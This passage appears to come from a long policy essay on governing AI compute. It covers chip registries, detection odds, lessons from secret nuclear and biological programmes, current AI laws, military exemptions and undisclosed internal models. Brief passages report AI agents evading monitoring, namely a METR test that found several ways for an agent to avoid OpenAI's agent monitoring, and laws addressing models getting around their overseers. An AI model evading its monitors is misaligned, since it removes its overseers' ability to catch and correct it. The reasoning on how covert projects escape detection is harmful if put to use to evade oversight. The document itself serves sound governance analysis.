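| Registering clusters by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

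A chip registry works well because a project scattered across sites wastes some of its compute and so needs more chips in total. The project also needs more staff to install and maintain the chips, and any staff member could report it. Inspecting one site may also produce evidence about the others. But many chips already in use can't support location checks, so a registry would have a gap until those chips wore out. Rahman rated internet traffic monitoring poorly because most traffic is encrypted and its volume needn't be unusual. Limits on internet speed would work against non-state groups but would place an extreme burden on everyone else.

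No countermeasure rates higher than medium against a state, which can control its own registry and intimidate potential informants. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, not measurements, but they fit the history of chip smuggling, where much of the evidence has come from people and paperwork.

### Whether general computing can be governed

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, rejects the whole approach. In Ansari's summary, Mueller sees AI compute as nothing more than "distributed computing". A government that wanted to regulate something so general would have to control all the world's computers and networks, and he doesn't think that is realistic. Progress in distributed training strengthens his argument, as does the fact that the same chips can train a dangerous model, recommend videos or simulate the weather.

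The argument is strong against the goal of preventing every forbidden use of computers, but most proposals for compute governance aim only to make large violations risky. Rahman argues that no single tool would defeat a determined state, but that registries, informants, inspections and ordinary intelligence work could together make a large hidden project detectable again. Financial investigators could also help, since buying enough hardware for a frontier run leaves a trail of payments.

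Several imperfect layers can be enough when combined. If each of Baker and colleagues' six layers had only a 30 per cent chance of revealing a violation, and their failures were independent, at least one would reveal it 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7^6). The three personnel layers alone would do so 66 per cent of the time. The true figures could be lower, because a government that silences its staff weakens both whistleblowing and interviews. More layers also mean more false alarms. If each of the six wrongly flagged 3 per cent of innocent operators, about 17 per cent of innocent operators would be flagged at least once, so an overseer would usually want two kinds of evidence before acting.

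Whether 66 or 88 per cent is enough depends on what the violator expects to gain. It might deter a company that could lose its business, but not a state that believes the winner of an AI race will dominate the world. The estimate is also for large projects, because Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for uses of thousands of chips over several months and deliberately excluded smaller activities. Mueller is largely right about a group that runs a downloaded model on 40 rented chips. Almost the only people in a position to notice are the company that rents out the chips and the group's own members.

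## Case histories of secret weapons programmes

Nobody has publicly exposed a secret AI project, so there is no direct evidence of how well informants and inspectors would detect one. Secret weapons programmes provide indirect evidence. Since the 1970s, several states, a smuggling network and a rich cult have hidden weapons work from inspectors, intelligence agencies or the police. Enough is public about five cases to show who found them and how late.

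### Iraq's undeclared buildings

Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which almost every state without nuclear weapons promises not to make them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, visited the sites that Iraq declared and checked that no nuclear material had gone missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a secret weapons programme. Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq’s Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimate that between 1981 and 1991 the programme used $5–10 billion in equipment and labour, and employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. By the end, Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

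Much of this went on in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the inspectors knew well. In *Timeline Iraq*, Baute (2004), who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, blames the design of the system, because governments had assumed that states would keep their word and so asked the agency only to verify declarations. Even when inspectors can detect a violation, detection is of limited use if the violator can finish before anyone responds. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq planned a crash programme using uranium from inspected reactor fuel. The IAEA later judged that this would have been easy to detect but could still have brought Iraq to a bomb sooner. War damage stopped the programme.

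Western intelligence agencies knew more about Iraq's nuclear programme than the IAEA's inspectors did. Kelley (2023), who took part in the later inspections, recalls in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that American aircraft bombed a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim on the third night of the 1991 air campaign. The United States knew that the plant was a major secret producer of refined uranium ore, but the IAEA didn't. Western agencies had also followed Iraq's purchases of enrichment equipment for years, and European newspapers had written about them.

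After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council gave inspectors access to any place, person or document. Iraq's first declaration was a few paragraphs long and mentioned nothing illicit, but inspectors found undeclared facilities within weeks. The Council had allowed 45 days to remove or destroy the programme, but the work took until early 1994. Iraq denied the purpose of its main weapon-design centre until August 1995. That month Hussein Kamel, who had supervised the weapons programmes, defected, and the government rushed to hand over documents before he could talk.

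Kelley estimates that the nuclear inspectors spent about 3,000 person-days in the field between 1991 and 1995, excluding logistical support. That is roughly eight person-years, while the programme they were inspecting involved 27,000 people. With unlimited access, a fairly small team could uncover most of a very large programme. But that access was imposed on a defeated country, and no government would volunteer for it.

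Inspectors' correct findings did not always persuade governments. In March 2003, after 247 inspections at 147 sites, the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded that month, and the search that followed found nothing to contradict the agency.

### Iran under the stronger rules

The failure in Iraq led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, a voluntary extra agreement under which a state reports much more and inspectors can ask to take samples almost anywhere in the country. According to the IAEA, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements had one in force in 2024.

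The stronger rules gave inspectors access to undeclared locations in Iran. Inspectors had missed the country's secret enrichment plant at Natanz, which an exile group revealed in August 2002. The United States, Britain and France announced another, at Fordow, in September 2009. Iran followed the Additional Protocol for two periods but never ratified it. During the second period, inspectors used the protocol to visit three undeclared locations in 2019 and 2020. They found man-made uranium particles at all three, the IAEA (2025) reported. Iran had extensively cleaned up a fourth location.

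In May 2025 the agency concluded that three of the four locations had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that ended in the early 2000s. It found no evidence of a current programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. Iran also kept material or equipment from the old programme at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025). The Additional Protocol therefore produced solid evidence, but mostly of work that had stopped more than 15 years earlier.

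It also works only while the state cooperates. Iran stopped applying it in February 2021. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and the agency withdrew its inspectors. Some inspections of undamaged sites resumed later that year but stopped again when the United States and Israel attacked in February 2026. Since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) states that the agency doesn't know exactly where one declared enrichment plant is. In September its board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

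By mid-November 2026, the International Atomic Energy Agency had been unable to locate 440.9 kilograms of Iran's uranium, enriched nearly to weapons grade, for 17 months. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the United States has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. If an AI overseer lost track of a computing cluster for 17 months, the cluster's operator would have time for five consecutive 100-day training runs.

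### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He took designs for enrichment centrifuges home to Pakistan, which based its programme on them. From about 1987 his network sold designs and parts to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya, through businesspeople in places such as Dubai, Malaysia and Switzerland. Estimates of what Libya paid start at around $100 million.

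Intelligence agencies, not inspectors, exposed Khan's network. In October 2003 they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to an Italian port. Libya gave up its programme that December, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004, about 17 years after the first sales. American and British agencies had been watching parts of the network for several years and chose to wait. Kelley writes that they knew a lot about Libya's dealings with Khan but were all surprised to discover that Libya had also received bomb drawings.

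Khan resembles an insider who steals a model's weights, but his customers had much more left to do than a buyer of stolen weights, who gets a finished product. Libya had designs, parts and coaching from people who had already succeeded, and Kelley still describes its programme as failing when Libya gave it up.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans such weapons, and then greatly expanded its own programme. Around 1974 it created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation for drug and vaccine research that hid much of the weapons work. Estimates of the whole programme's peak workforce run as high as about 60,000 people.

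The Convention provides for no inspections. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States voiced suspicions the next year, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. The dispute stayed open until a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

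Uppsala University (2026) finds that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight. Oversight is difficult in biology for practical reasons. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons, and that the building around it may hold valuable trade secrets. Later talks on inspections failed partly over commercial confidentiality and the secrecy of biological defence research. Data centres pose the same difficulty, though they are much easier to see.

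The Soviet case also suggests that a large secret can last. If each of 60,000 people had even a 1 per cent chance of talking each year, independently of the others, the secret would have come out almost at once. But most knew only their own part of the work, and the state could punish anyone who spoke. Estimates of what whistleblowers would reveal therefore shouldn't count every employee as a possible source.

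### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case of a rich non-state group seeking weapons of mass destruction. In 1995, US Senate investigators estimated its assets at about $1 billion and its membership at some 10,000 in Japan and 30,000 in Russia. From 1990 the cult tried to make biological weapons, and later the nerve agent sarin. It also bought a sheep station in Australia, where it looked into mining uranium. A commonly quoted estimate of the chemical programme's cost is $30 million.

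Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks caused no known deaths. Aum had some well-educated scientists but almost nobody with experience of this kind of work, and its leader, Shoko Asahara, chose people for loyalty and expected quick results. Secrecy made it hard to consult outsiders who could have spotted mistakes. The chemical programme was more effective, and an attack in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 killed eight people. But the large plant meant to produce sarin by the tonne never worked properly. The sarin that cult members released on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995 was an impure batch, made in a hurry because Asahara expected a police raid. It killed at least 13 people and injured thousands.

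Police could have acted much earlier. Local residents complained of fumes near the cult's compound in July 1994, and by November forensic scientists had found traces of sarin breakdown products in soil from the area. A national newspaper reported the finding on New Year's Day. But police were cautious because Aum was a registered religion. Investigations were also split between prefectures, and no Japanese law yet banned making sarin. In Matsumoto, police had spent months suspecting a local man whose wife was among the victims. They eventually scheduled the raid for 22 March, but the cult attacked the Tokyo subway on 20 March.

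Lack of money would not stop a similar group from developing AI today. At DeepSeek's prices, $30 million would pay for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 five times over, though not for the staff or the earlier experiments. Aum's weaknesses could well ruin a training project too, because training also requires experienced people who are free to report failure. Those weaknesses matter much less to a group that downloads a working model someone else has built.

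### How much a clean record proves

None of the five came to light through routine inspection.

| Programme | Began | Exposed | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, nuclear | about 1981 | 1991 | Defeat in war, then inspections without limits |
| Iran, nuclear | mid-1980s | 2002 | An exile group |
| Khan's sales | about 1987 | 2003–04 | Intelligence agencies and a seized cargo |
| Soviet Union, biological | expanded about 1974 | 1989–92 | A defector, then a change of government |
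| Aum Shinrikyo | 1990 | 1995 | Its own attacks |

These cases are famous partly because something went wrong. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviews the wider nuclear record and finds it more encouraging. The paper compares three kinds of agreement: the ban on new nuclear states, the American–Russian limits on missiles and warheads, and the bans on nuclear tests. In each, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failures.

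The older, weaker inspection rules did not stop Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria from building secret nuclear facilities. But no member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has acquired a nuclear weapon while still in it (North Korea announced its withdrawal first), and no state is known to have tried to divert a significant amount of nuclear material from a site under those rules.

The clean record is weaker evidence than it sounds because verification has so rarely been tested. Baker calls Additional Protocols "nearly untested" against secret weapons work, with Iran as the one partial exception. Only one serious secret violation has been alleged under the three American–Russian treaties with extensive inspections. The evidence is best for the worldwide network of nuclear test sensors, which detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

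A system that catches only 37 per cent of violations would still catch three out of three about one time in 20, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. A system that catches 61 per cent would catch six out of six about as often. The record also looks better than it should because undetected violations are missing from it. If a system catches half of all violations and there have been six, the public will hear of three on average, and the record will show three caught out of three.

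Baker recognises this problem but gives two reasons to think that few nuclear secrets remain. States want nuclear weapons largely for deterrence and prestige, which work only if others know about the weapons, and new governments often reveal what old ones hid. These are good reasons to doubt that an undiscovered nuclear power exists, but they are weaker for programmes that a state abandoned halfway. The Additional Protocol has also existed for less than 30 years, and some older secrets took nearly 20 to emerge. The IAEA is cautious too. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, noted in 2026 that the agency had concluded for 75 states that all nuclear material was in peaceful use, but was still evaluating another 63 with Additional Protocols.

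Neither of Baker's reasons applies well to AI. A state that uses a secret model for hacking or weapons research gains more if its rivals don't know about it. On the other hand, the small number of known attempts may mean that inspections deterred states from trying, a success that wouldn't appear in a count of detections.

### Where chips differ from uranium

Advanced chips and enriched uranium are both scarce, very hard to make and essential to the final product. That is why Baker thinks verification for AI could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons, at least for training runs on thousands of specialised chips. He sets two conditions. Engineers would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and states would need to start with a partial system that they could strengthen later, as they did with nuclear inspections. He estimates that inspecting data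 centres would cost no more than roughly what states already accept for nuclear sites. (The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022.)

A secret data centre is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than a secret enrichment plant. States have almost no peaceful reason to hide an enrichment plant, so finding a hidden one is strong evidence of a weapons programme. A company may keep a data centre secret just to protect its business plans, and nearly everything that AI chips do is legal.

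Uranium also leaves traces, and inspectors could collect particles in Iran long after the work had stopped. But a cluster used for a forbidden training run looks like any other once the run is over and the owner has deleted the logs, so investigators would have to rely on purchase records, witnesses or the model itself.

The amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same, so the IAEA can work with fixed quantities. It times its visits, usually every one, three or twelve months, to catch a diversion before anyone could finish a weapon. An AI overseer would have to keep revising both the quantity and the timetable, because the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold every few years.

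The most important difference is that a trained model can be copied. Every additional bomb needs its own uranium, so inspectors who arrive late can still limit the size of an arsenal. Copying a model takes no more training compute, and seizing the cluster that trained it doesn't recover the copies.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 methods that the IAEA uses. A shared database of news, patents, research papers and shipping data transfers best, because independent researchers could build one without anybody's permission. Krawec rates voluntary reporting by developers as moderately feasible. Itemised inventories, which are central to nuclear inspections, rate low for now because no international body has the power to demand them. A treaty could grant that power, but of these three methods, only the database could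 help find a project whose owner doesn't disclose it, and only if the project leaves public traces.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley doubts that better verification technology will be enough to get an agreement. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Each figure reflected how much uncertainty and spying the government would tolerate, rather than seismology. That year's treaty did not cover underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections.

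Daley applies this to an imagined deal in which the United States and China declare every training run above a set amount of compute. To check it, monitors would want chip inventories, network traffic and records of how busy the chips were. The same data could show how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, which sites do military work and how a leading laboratory runs its experiments. Better analysis, including by AI, would extract more of these secrets, and could do so years later from stored copies.

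A government that fears spying will disclose less. Its rival is then less certain that it is complying, and domestic opponents of the deal can cite every remaining gap as proof that cheating is possible. They demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can shrink the range of deals that both sides would accept.

The nuclear cases offer some support. Kelley reports that nearly all the American inspectors on the early Iraqi missions belonged to the US intelligence community. Iran now argues that its enemies used the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and that the American reward could tempt inspectors to spy. Whatever the merits of those charges, other governments can see that a country under inspection was bombed.

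But the loop can be broken. Baker notes that the Soviet Union rejected inspections in the talks that led to the 1972 arms treaties, leaving satellites as the only agreed means of checking compliance. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, it let American monitors live beside one of its missile plants. The two countries also told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The change was largely political, but it also helped that the monitors only checked what left the plant and did not go inside.

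Daley proposes a similar approach for AI, in which the inspected side could confirm what the monitors collected and kept, so that it wouldn't have to trust them to ignore its secrets. He says experts trusted by all sides should test how easily a cheat could evade the system and how much secret information the system leaks, before governments settle their positions. He concedes that nobody has shown this can work against a hostile state, and that a country expecting a lasting lead would have little reason to join. He cites as a precedent a group of scientists who spent two decades developing methods for the nuclear test ban, but he thinks AI would need much shorter cycles.

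## What current laws cover, from companies to militaries

No treaty limits how much computing power anyone may use to train a model, so domestic and European law determine what an overseer can demand today. The most important laws for advanced models are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Each applies its strictest rules above a compute threshold and relies on developers to report when they have crossed it. This works reasonably well for large companies with products to sell, but much less well for other developers.

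### Triggers, duties and fines

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact, according to its *Article 51* (2026). A Commission question-and-answer page lists criteria that include test results, the number of users and access to tools. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The developer must then test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

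California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) puts most duties on "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, including affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. New York copied most of this in March 2026, and its version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

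| Rules | Trigger | Main duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a safety plan and model reports, report incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours and file a disclosure statement | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
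| China's 2023 generative AI measures | A public service that could sway opinion | Pass a security assessment and register the algorithm | Orders to correct or suspend the service, and penalties under other laws |
| US Executive Order 14110, revoked January 2025 | 10^26 FLOP, or a very large cluster | Report training runs, safety tests and clusters | None set in the order |

Under the assumptions used earlier for other models, 10^25 FLOP takes about 1,160 H100s running for 100 days, and 10^26 takes about 11,600 running for the same time. The American order's rule for clusters applied from 10^20 operations a second, which is about 50,000 H100s working with 8-bit numbers.

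Under the European Commission's *Article 101* (2026), a company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe a fine of €300 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. At DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation, the smallest training run the California law covers, 10^26 FLOP, would cost about $160 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 1 per cent of that.

Both state laws also allow fines only against large frontier developers. A start-up with rich investors and few customers could train a model with far more than 10^26 FLOP. It would still have to publish a basic report when it released the model and disclose serious incidents, but it could not be fined under either law for failing to do so.

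Both states also define an incident narrowly. The theft of a frontier model's weights is reportable as such only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence agency stole a company's best model and nobody was hurt, the company could have no duty under these laws to tell anyone.

New York's original law, signed in December 2025, was stricter. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that it required yearly independent audits, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and covered models distilled from frontier models. The March amendments removed all three provisions. The distillation clause probably matters most for developers behind the frontier, since a distilled copy can take far less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

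China has no compute threshold. Its 2023 measures apply to generative AI services offered to the public and exclude organisations that develop the technology without doing so. A ChinaTalk writer observed in July that the government did not seem to check new models for hacking or biological abilities, and that Kimi K3 had been released without obvious scrutiny. The writer also noted that developers talk to regulators regularly and informally. A developer that expects a crackdown may ask permission when no rule requires it, so the state probably has more control than the written rules give it.

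### How much depends on self-reporting

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on developers' own compute figures. None has an independent technical way to check those figures or detect unreported training runs. Britain has no statutory duty to report, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers.

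The EU has the strongest powers once it knows about a model. The Commission can demand documents and access to the model, and can fine a developer that refuses. It has been able to enforce the Act since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's (2025) timetable. But these powers don't help it find a model that its developer hasn't disclosed.

California relies partly on employees to report problems. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage critical risks if they report a serious danger or a violation, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for doing so. New York dropped its equivalent section in March. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027 and must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders could verify that the law covers a developer.

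### Four developers under the same laws

A large company faces nearly all of these duties. Grok 4's training run used five times the computation of the American threshold and 50 times that of the European one. A company that sells such a model in Europe and the United States can't easily deny that the model exists, and it has revenue and a reputation to lose. Self-reporting is a reasonable basis for overseeing such companies, although an overseer still has to trust what they report about unreleased models.

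A small firm that trains a model like DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, falls outside both state laws. In the EU, it has the ordinary duties of a model provider, including keeping technical documents, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of its training data. If it releases the model under an open-source licence, it can skip most of the documentation. The Commission could designate the model as a systemic risk, but somebody would first have to notice that it was dangerous. California's legislators anticipated this problem and wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Training keeps getting cheaper, so that legislation may be needed fairly soon.

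A small firm could also fine-tune somebody else's frontier model. The state definitions count compute from both the original training run and later modifications, but they aren't entirely clear about when a firm that only did the fine-tuning becomes a frontier developer. Cooley advises such firms to check whether they qualify.

Current laws are harder to apply to a volunteer network spread across several countries. The largest public example, Covenant-72B, used about a twentieth of the compute set as the EU threshold and a two-hundredth of the American one. Even if a later network passed both, the AI Act might not apply to it. The Act covers individuals and any "other body" that puts a model on the EU market, which means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", even if free of charge. Volunteers who gave away their model could argue that their activity was not commercial. Non-European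 providers of systemic-risk models must also appoint a representative in the EU, and a network without a central organiser might have nobody to make the appointment.

The wording of New York's law fits the network better. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a person to include any "group of persons acting in concert", and it applies if even part of the development happens in the state, so one contributor in Brooklyn might be enough to bring the network under it. But the network would have no revenue, so the state could not fine it under this law. A criminal gang or a cult would be in the same position and would have less reason to report anything. Ordinary criminal law covers what such a group does with a model, such as hacking or making weapons, but usually only after the crime has started.

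None of these laws covers military laboratories. New York's definition of a person includes only non-governmental groups. California's SB 53 excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A company that trains a model for the Pentagon may therefore have fewer duties than one that trains the same model for the public.

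### Why defence is exempt

The AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever runs them. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* reproduces the official reasons, which are that the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to member states and that public international law is a more suitable framework for military matters. The first reason legally limits what the EU can do. The second is weaker when applied to AI development, since international law regulates how armies fight but has no rules about training runs.

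The word "exclusively" limits the exemption, so a general-purpose model that a company sells to both hospitals and armies stays under the Act for its civilian uses. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points to the difficulty of separating national security, which is exempt, from public security, which is not exempt and includes much police work. European defence firms are already building and using AI systems under the exemption, according to Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, but it remains unclear who decides where civilian use begins.

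The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention excludes national defence entirely. States also need not apply it to activities that protect national security, though these must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. The only AI treaty meant to be legally binding therefore leaves out the actors most capable of running a large covert project.

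Governments still have some checks on their own militaries. Parliaments vote on budgets, auditors examine spending, and many states must review new weapons for compliance with the laws of war. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required senior officials to review such weapons before development and again before use. But most of these checks concern spending or weapons, and a general-purpose model is not obviously a weapon. A legislature might notice the cost of 58,000 H100s, but if the budget were classified, only a few members would see it, and they could not tell the public.

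### What is known about military programmes

As far as the public record shows, the US military still relies on companies for frontier models, and its access to them is growing. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most capable models before releasing them to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, helps run the scheme and sets the classified threshold for which models qualify.

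The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, but the government has other ways to put pressure on companies. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* notes that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and that Anthropic had sued. Disputes like this could give the military a reason to want a model that no supplier can withhold, though this is speculation. Early access to commercial models would reduce that need.

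Outsiders can't judge how the scheme works because its terms are secret. Conner (2026) wrote in October, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, that the administration still hadn't published the framework, which was due within 60 days of the order. It was unclear which models the framework covered or whether developers could also share those models with foreign governments.

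Less is known about China. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Meta's open-weight Llama model for military intelligence work, which falls well short of training a frontier model. ChinaTalk published an explicitly fictional scenario in which the security services keep the full version of a secret Chinese model and the public gets a weakened one. Irene Zhang, who wrote it, drew on real precedents such as China's highly classified early nuclear and satellite programme. Zhang also thinks secrecy would be difficult because China has few leading AI researchers, they know one another, and many have worked abroad. The state would therefore find it easier to take over part of an existing company than to build a secret laboratory from nothing. If so, well-known researchers suddenly going quiet might be a better warning sign than the construction of a new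 laboratory.

For other countries, the public record shows mostly national projects run through companies, like South Korea's, and defence firms building specialised systems. This doesn't rule out secret programmes, because the laws above don't require any military to disclose one.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

A company can also hide a model, and the law does little to prevent this because many duties begin only when the model reaches somebody else. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. A developer could train a model far above 10^25 FLOP, use it only for its own research and have a good argument that the Act doesn't apply yet. The duty to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold supports the opposite reading, because a developer can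 meet it before releasing anything.

California goes further and requires a large frontier developer's safety plan to cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. The developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. New York will require the same, but its regulator must agree to any different schedule. In both states, developers must also report critical safety incidents that involve internal use. New York also bars a large developer from even developing a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. All these duties can apply to a model no customer has seen, but both states still depend mostly on what developers choose to tell them.

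Companies have had commercial reasons to release their best models quickly, but this may change. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it announced the model and gave access to about 50 organisations, then to roughly 200 by June. Another company could have said nothing. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a self-described speculative forum essay, suggests that a company whose AI systems are rapidly improving their successors might keep quiet to avoid alarming its government, attracting spies or provoking rivals to speed up. The essay rates this as somewhat unlikely but plausible.

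There are good objections. The company would need enormous amounts of money and electricity, investors want to see products, and hundreds of employees might talk. The essay's main reply is that AI systems could do much of the work, so fewer people would need to know. Under the whistleblowing formula used earlier, if each person has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the project in a year, cutting the number who know from 500 to 20 lowers the chance of a report from 99 per cent to 18 per cent. The other objections are harder to answer. The company could finance the work by selling weaker models, but it would still need very large data centres, which outsiders would see even if they couldn't tell what ran inside.

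### Evaluators who need an invitation

Some companies have begun to let outside organisations examine their work. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside banks. It can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

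This kind of access can uncover things no published report would contain. In October METR described a three-week test of the system OpenAI used to watch its AI agents. The testers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that when the test began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

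Unlike a bank examiner, who has legal authority to enter, METR has access to Anthropic because the company agreed to it. A company with something to hide can refuse, so the evaluators' good results at two willing companies are weak evidence about unwilling ones.

Government testing also depends on developers' consent. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to submit new models to CAISI, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. OpenAI has called for CAISI's tests to become mandatory. The article suggests that commercial interest may play a part, because mandatory testing would favour large companies and could shut cheap Chinese open-weight models out of the American market. Mandatory testing would still cover developers that don't volunteer, but small developers would have to be able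 to afford it.

### What pending measures would change

The United States has no federal law on how companies build, test or release frontier models, as Representative Lori Trahan said in June in remarks reproduced in thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*. Trahan wants the largest companies to follow published safety plans and undergo audits, with federally accredited private inspectors working inside their laboratories. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress is milder. According to The Next Web, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic has promised to revise that wording.

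Both proposals regulate companies, and as publicly described, neither would bind foreign states or the US military's own projects. The Chip Security Act is closer to passing, but it covers where exported chips are, not what anyone trains on them. Bills the present Congress hasn't passed will lapse in early January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses, so the sponsors of any frontier AI law will probably have to start again. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws. If it did so without creating equivalent duties, even California's rules on internal use could disappear.

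China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October. AsiaOne reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts foreign use through a website or app, as well as technology that is already public. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk. The controls would bind companies and other exporters in China and might slow the spread of the most capable models to foreign groups, but they would not limit what the Chinese state or army develops at home.

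Of these proposals, only Britain's is addressed to states. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. G20 agreements are normally political promises that no court can enforce, and the government's outline doesn't settle whether this one would apply to militaries. Burnham has also suggested that international principles should come before the British AI law that a parliamentary committee requested in September. Britain's own frontier developers could therefore remain under a voluntary system throughout 2027, while the government asks other countries to accept independent checks.

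## Treaty designs and estimates of what a covert project could do

Current laws leave governments free to train almost any model, and binding them would take an agreement between states. Two groups have designed such agreements in detail. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction, proposed a halt. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a slowdown. Both designs depend heavily on how much a covert project could achieve, which depends on more than the number of chips it hides.

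### A halt enforced by counting chips

Under MIRI's proposal (Scher and colleagues), the United States and China would lead a coalition and verify each other's compliance. The table gives the main limits. The training costs are calculated from DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation.

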